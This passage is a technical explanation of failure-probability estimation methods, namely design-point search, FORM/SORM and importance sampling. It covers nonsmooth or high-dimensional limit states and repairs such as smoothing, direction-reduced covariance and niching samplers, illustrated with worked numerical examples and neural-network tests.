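The second test used an MNIST network and uniform noise of up to 0.15 per pixel. The earlier black-box method needed at least 500 moves per stage to reach the average estimate that the gradient-based sampler reached with 10, and its results varied much more. With fewer moves, the black-box method greatly underestimated the failure probability. The reference value came from a long run of the gradient-based sampler, with 4,096 points, 200 moves per stage and 200 repetitions. The black-box methods also approached this value with enough moves, which is some evidence that it is right.

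The sampler also ran on two ImageNet networks, with one image for each. On one network, ResNet18, the black-box method of Webb and colleagues returned a failure probability of zero even with many points and moves. The gradient-based versions of the sampler gave nonzero estimates that varied less between runs than those from a version that moved its points without gradients. No reference value was available for these networks, so the test shows that the estimates are repeatable but not that they are correct. If every run follows the gradients to the same errors and misses others, the estimates will agree and still be too low. An adversarial attack can partly check for this, because finding a misclassified image much closer to the original than any the sampler reached would show that the sampler missed a failure region.

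## Where nonsmooth boundaries and thousands of inputs break the method

Each tool described so far needs different information about g. The design-point search uses its gradient, FORM uses a tangent plane, SORM uses second derivatives, and design-point sampling requires only a check of whether each draw fails. A nonsmooth g can therefore break some of these tools while the others still work. Thousands of inputs can cause different problems even when g is smooth.

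### Crash indicators and missing gradients

Some simulators return only "crash" or "no crash". If g is 1 for a safe run and −1 for a crash, its gradient is zero everywhere except on the boundary, where it does not exist. HL-RF divides by the squared length of the gradient, so it cannot take a step. Finite differences do not help, because two neighbouring runs usually give the same value. If the runs fall on opposite sides of the boundary, the estimated slope has magnitude 2/h, which depends only on the spacing h that the analyst chose.

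Vořechovský designed a search for simulators of this kind. It needs only a label for each run, and "no result" can be one of the labels.

1. Surround the origin with spheres that leave probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on outside them, and spread candidate points over each sphere.
2. Once a run fails, add candidates whose two nearest completed runs have different labels, since the boundary must pass nearby.
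3. Score each candidate by the probability that running it would settle. With n inputs, the score is the distance to the nearest completed run, raised to the power n, times the geometric mean of the densities at the two points.
4. Run the simulator at the candidate with the highest score, and repeat.
5. To estimate pf, give every point in the space the label of its nearest completed run.

Covering the spheres out to the radius where the probability of falling outside is one in a million takes about 100 candidates with two inputs and 1,300 with twenty. Vořechovský warns that the search can miss small, closed failure regions and that, with many inputs, a few runs can make the failure region look much too large. The related method in *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) tracks the exact geometry between runs and works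 only up to about eight inputs.

### Controllers that switch manoeuvres

A controller can make g jump even when all its inputs are continuous. Suppose a car brakes when its controller calculates that there is room to stop, and swerves otherwise. It brakes when u₂ is below 3, with g = 2.5 − 0.5u₁. It swerves when u₂ is 3 or more, and swerving always fails, with g = −0.3.

HL-RF starts at the origin, follows the slope of the braking margin, and stops at (5, 0). This point passes both checks because g is zero there and the gradient is parallel to the line from the origin to the point. But the nearest failure is at (0, 3), where g jumps from 2.5 to −0.3 without equalling zero. FORM at (5, 0) gives a failure probability about 4,700 times too low.

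If the simulator records which manoeuvre the car chose, the analyst can search each one separately. Repeatedly halving the interval between a safe run and a failed one then locates the switch without computing slopes. Discrete inputs create similar jumps in standard normal space, and Ansys found that its adaptive sampler needed more runs to reach the same accuracy on problems with discrete inputs.

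### Kinks that SORM cannot see

In a ReLU network, all the bending happens at the kinks where its flat pieces meet. Two ReLUs are enough to build the function

g = 3 − u₂ + 0.5|u₁|,

which has its design point at (0, 3), exactly on a kink. SORM with derivatives from either side finds no curvature and returns FORM's estimate of 0.00135. Numerical integration gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, so both are 2.7 times too high.

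Finite differences across the kink do find curvature, but its size is 1/h:

| Step h | Apparent curvature | Breitung's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.01 | 100 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

Smaller steps make the estimate worse here, although they normally make a derivative more accurate. Design-point sampling still works well, needing about 630 draws around (0, 3) to reach a coefficient of variation δ of 10%, compared with 340 for a flat boundary at the same distance. A design point on a kink can still be hard to find with a gradient search, but not with the mixed-integer search that works on small networks.

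### A corner with ten inputs

The sampler performs worse when the failure boundary has kinks in many directions at once. Suppose a system fails only when ten independent standard normal inputs all exceed 1. The exact failure probability is Φ(−1)¹⁰, or 1.0 × 10⁻⁸. The nearest failure is the corner where every input equals 1, at a distance of √10 = 3.16, so FORM gives 7.8 × 10⁻⁴. This is about 77,000 times too high because FORM replaces the corner with a plane through it, and so counts every point where the inputs add up to 10 or more as a failure.

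HL-RF would not even find the corner. The input furthest below 1 determines g, so the gradient involves only that input. Each step sets one input to 1 and the rest to 0, and the next step does the same with a different input. The search keeps moving between points at distance 1 from the origin and never gets closer to failure.

With the centre at the true corner, sampling is unbiased but slow. A draw fails only if all ten coordinates land on the far side of the centre, which happens once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 draws. Each input multiplies the ratio of the second moment to pf² by

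exp(1)Φ(−2)/Φ(−1)² = 2.457,

and 2.457¹⁰ is about 8,000, so a δ of 10% takes about 800,000 draws. That is still far fewer than the 10 billion that plain Monte Carlo would need. But an analyst who stopped after 1,000 draws would have a 38% chance of seeing no failures at all.

| Inputs that must exceed 1 | Exact pf | FORM | Draws that fail | Draws for δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.079 | 1 in 4 | 500 |
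| 5 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.013 | 1 in 32 | 8,900 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 1,024 | 800,000 |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in a million | 6.4 billion |

Moving the centre deeper helps only a little. The best position, with every input at about 1.35, still takes 430,000 draws.

Bai, Dieker and Lam (2023) use this kind of region in *Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event Simulation* to show how weak the usual efficiency guarantee can be. The region is convex, so it has a single dominating point, and the polynomial growth limit that Bai and colleagues proved still holds. But for a corner, the degree of that polynomial equals the number of inputs. With ten inputs, doubling an already high threshold multiplies the number of draws required by about 1,000. If the number of inputs grows while the threshold stays fixed, the number of draws required grows exponentially and the guarantee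 fails.

An analyst who knows which limit states form the corner can avoid the problem. The system has ten limit states in parallel, each with β = 1 and all with perpendicular directions, so the first-order system formula gives Φ(−1)¹⁰ exactly. If the simulator returns only the combined g, the analyst can't see this structure from its output.

### Where the probability lies with a thousand inputs

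With two or three inputs, most draws land near the origin. With n inputs, a draw's distance from the origin averages about √n, with a standard deviation that stays near 0.7 however large n becomes. A typical draw of 1,000 inputs is about 31.6 from the origin. The density is highest at the origin, but so little volume lies near it that practically no draws land there. A design point at β = 4 is deep inside this nearly empty region.

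β alone then provides almost no information about pf. The chi-square upper bound treats every point farther than β from the origin as a failure. For β = 4, it rises from 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ with two inputs to 0.10 with ten and 0.72 with twenty. There is no useful lower bound, since the failure region could be a thin spike that reaches inwards to distance 4. FORM's estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ depends entirely on the boundary being nearly flat.

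Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008) used this geometry to criticise the design point in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*. In Vořechovský's summary, most of pf comes from regions where the density is low but the volume is large, so the neighbourhood of the most likely failure may contribute almost nothing. Katafygiotis and Zuev conclude that choosing a suitable fixed sampling density is "practically impossible" for general nonlinear problems with many inputs.

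In an extreme example, a component receives 1,000 random pulses and fails when their total energy, the sum of the uᵢ², reaches 1,200. The true failure probability is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The boundary is a sphere of radius 34.6, so FORM gives Φ(−34.6), or about 10⁻²⁶³. Sampling around any one design point is no better, because the draws land about 47 from the origin, while the failures that matter lie just outside the sphere. Nearly every draw is a failure, yet 1,000 draws typically produce an estimate below 10⁻²⁰⁰. Plain Monte Carlo would get the right answer with 8 million runs, and directional simulation would need only a single ray.

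### The reply: only one direction has to move

On a flat boundary, the same geometry causes no problem. With 1,000 inputs and β = 4, a typical failure is 31.9 from the origin, 31.6 from the design point and at an angle of about 82 degrees to it. Failures have similar positions along α, averaging 4.2, but do not cluster around the design point. Moving the centre of the sampling density to u* shifts the draws by 4 along α and leaves the other 999 directions unchanged, so the draws stay about as far from the origin as typical failures. The number of draws needed therefore does not depend on n.

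The vibrating structure discussed earlier is a practical example. Its load history has 30,000 random pulses, but the boundary at each instant is flat, so Au and Beck's mixture needs only a few dozen histories.

So the dispute is about how flat real boundaries are. By Breitung's formula, FORM's estimate at β = 3 is within about 10% of the true failure probability only if the curvatures add up to less than about 0.07. If that total is spread equally over 1,000 inputs, each curvature has to be below 0.00007. The hundred-input paraboloid exceeds the 0.07 limit, and the boundaries of ImageNet classifiers may too.

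*Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* takes the middle position that FORM may work well in many engineering problems with many inputs but gives no measure of its own accuracy. Valdebenito, Pradlwarter and Schuëller (2010), in *The role of the design point for calculating failure probabilities*, examine the number of inputs together with structural nonlinearity. They are right to consider both, because the energy and vibration examples both have many inputs and differ only in the shape of the boundary.

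Tests on flat boundaries cannot settle the question. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) tests subset simulation on a problem where failure occurs when the sum of 1,000 normal inputs exceeds a limit, and finds it fairly accurate and far more efficient than plain Monte Carlo. But this boundary is flat, so one gradient gives its design point exactly. At a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰, design-point sampling would need about 1,000 runs for the gradient plus 730 draws, while subset simulation with 3,000 samples at each of ten levels uses nearly 30,000 runs.

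### How far the sampling covariance can stray

A correct centre is not enough if the draws have the wrong spread. The earlier condition that the covariance matrix stay close to the identity comes from Au and Beck's *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions* (2002), and the formula for widened densities shows how close it has to be. If every standard deviation is off by a small fraction ε, the second moment grows by a factor of roughly

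exp(2nε²).

To keep this factor below 2, the standard deviations have to be right to within about 6% with 100 inputs, 2% with 1,000 and 0.6% with 10,000.

The same reasoning explains why densities fitted to random preliminary samples generally fail. Fitting a full covariance matrix to m failed samples leaves a small error in each entry, and together these errors multiply the second moment by roughly exp(n²/2m). With 1,000 inputs, keeping this factor to three requires about 500,000 failed samples, more than most analysts would need for the estimate itself. Ansys recommends adaptive samplers of this type only for up to twenty random variables.

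### Repair: a smoother limit state

The fix that takes the least computing is often to record more from each run. For example, replacing a crash indicator with the time to collision and impact speed from the driving studies gives g a slope without any extra computing.

*Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2026) describes samplers that replace the failure indicator with a smooth curve, Φ(−g/σ) in the sign convention used here. When σ is large, near misses count partly as failures, and as σ shrinks the curve approaches the original step. The smoothing needs a g that measures how close a sample came to failing. If g only takes the values 1 and −1, the smoothed indicator also takes only two values.

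Smoothing also makes gradient-based sampling possible. Tit and colleagues note that their gradient-guided moves work only on smooth densities, not on the step-shaped ones that the earlier black-box method used. Their tests on neural networks, described earlier, are the best evidence for smoothing.

A smooth surrogate model is another option, but it adds its own error. *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates* warns that treating the surrogate's prediction as exact can underestimate pf. Suppose a surrogate puts a flat boundary at β = 4, and its prediction of g has a standard error half as large as the scatter that the inputs cause. Averaging over that error gives Φ(−4/√1.25), or 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, more than five times the 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ from the surrogate alone. The paper's method fixes the error at a few chosen values, runs FORM or SORM for each and takes a weighted average. This corrects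 for the error that the surrogate estimates, but that estimate may be small near a real jump that the surrogate has smoothed over, where its predictions are worst.

### Repair: gradients averaged over many runs

The analyst can't follow the gradient of a failure indicator, because it has none, but can use the gradient of the probability of failure under added noise. To estimate its direction, the analyst samples around the origin with enlarged scatter and averages the positions of the samples that fail. The vector from the origin to this average gives the direction in which the probability rises fastest, which is α if the boundary is flat.

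The number of runs needed depends heavily on the number of inputs, n, because every irrelevant input adds noise to the average. For β = 4 and doubled standard deviations, 2.3% of draws fail, and finding α to within about 10 degrees takes 2,300 runs with ten inputs and 250,000 with a thousand.

Enlarging the scatter may also move the draws to where the system behaves quite differently. Doubling the standard deviations of 1,000 inputs moves the draws from a distance of 32 to 63, and in the energy example every such draw fails. Kinnear and DiazDelaO design their method for problems in which extra scatter might not make failure more common. The same caution applies to doubling the standard deviations to check for missed failures.

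### Repair: a few important directions

If failures differ from ordinary draws in only a few directions, the sampler can adapt in those directions and keep a standard deviation of 1 in the others. On a flat boundary at β = 4, the failed draws have a variance of 0.047 along α and exactly 1 in every other direction. With 1,000 inputs, the sampler can then estimate one variance instead of the 500,500 separate entries of a full covariance matrix.

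El Masri, Morio and Simatos (2021) prove that, by a standard measure of distance between distributions, the best directions are the eigenvectors of the ideal covariance matrix that have extreme eigenvalues. In these directions, failures are spread much more or much less than ordinary draws. In numerical experiments, these directions gave nearly optimal estimates as the number of inputs grew. But the ideal matrix describes the failures, so the analyst needs a sample of failures to estimate it. The repair therefore suits problems where failures are fairly easy to reach but a full covariance matrix is too large to fit.

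### Repair: samplers without a design point

Schueller and colleagues observed that some kinds of Monte Carlo simulation can handle many inputs. Many of these use Markov chains, but a standard Metropolis–Hastings chain fails with many inputs because it proposes a change to every input and then accepts or rejects the whole point. With 1,000 inputs and steps of standard deviation 1, a proposal typically doubles the squared distance from the origin, and the chance of accepting it is around exp(−500). Au and Beck's modified version accepts or rejects the change to each input separately, then checks once whether the new point is still in the required region. Katafygiotis and Zuev explain geometrically why the standard chain fails and the modified version works.

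These samplers can also miss part of the failure region. Kinnear and DiazDelaO test a sequential importance sampler on a function from Breitung's critique whose failure region, u₁ ≥ 4 or u₂ ≥ 5, is the same as in the two-margin example. The estimates from 100 runs form two clusters, depending on whether the run reached the region near u₁ = 4. The average of these estimates may be acceptable, but the estimate from a single run is not. HL-RF started from the origin happens to find (4, 0) on this function in two steps, although it missed the same point when the margins had a different form.

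Niching importance sampling, their alternative, borrows an idea from evolutionary algorithms, which keep separate populations around different solutions.

1. Start a chain at a random point and move it towards failure in stages.
2. Start another chain, but reject any point that seems to belong to a region already explored. Two points count as belonging to the same region unless g at their midpoint is further from failure than at both of them.
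3. When no new regions turn up, run longer chains from the failures found, and fit a mixture density that models direction and distance from the origin separately.
4. Correct the weights of the mixture, then sample from it and reweight as usual.

Kinnear and DiazDelaO ran the method and two sequential samplers 100 times each per problem. They report that the method consistently avoided the badly wrong estimates the others produced on several functions. It requires no gradients, but its midpoint test compares values of g, so with a crash indicator it would treat all safe points as one region and stop exploring too early. The planned number of chain steps also grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

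Gradients are still useful when they exist. *An efficient surrogate-aided importance sampling framework for reliability analysis* (2020) calculates that exploring the range from −5 to 5 in each of n inputs, with one point per unit of volume, takes 10ⁿ points. For large n, it recommends using gradients to search for several design points instead.

### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
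|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero at the starting point | The simulator reports only "safe" or "failed", or g is flat there | Record a margin such as time to collision. Otherwise use a label-based search if there are few inputs |
| g changes sign without passing through zero | A controller switches, or an input is discrete | Search each manoeuvre or discrete value separately, and locate the switch by halving intervals |
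| The search hops between points at the same distance | A corner or strong curvature | Split g into separate limit states, or shorten the steps |
| SORM gives exactly FORM's estimate | g is piecewise linear | Sample around the design point |
| The curvature keeps growing as the finite-difference step shrinks | The design point lies on a kink | Sample around the design point |
| Far fewer than half the draws fail | A corner, or a boundary that bends away in many directions | Check the search, use separate limit states where possible, and allow for many more draws |
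| Nearly every draw fails and the estimate is implausibly small | The boundary surrounds the origin, or the centre is too deep | Try directional simulation or a staged sampler, or move the centre |
| One draw supplies most of the estimate | A missed failure region, or a fitted covariance too far from the identity | Search again, and adapt the covariance in only a few directions |
| Repeated runs give two clusters of estimates | The sampler sometimes misses a region | Start from more places, and sample from a mixture that covers every region found |
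| The surrogate and the simulator disagree | The surrogate has smoothed over a jump or misplaced the boundary | Run the final sampling on the simulator |
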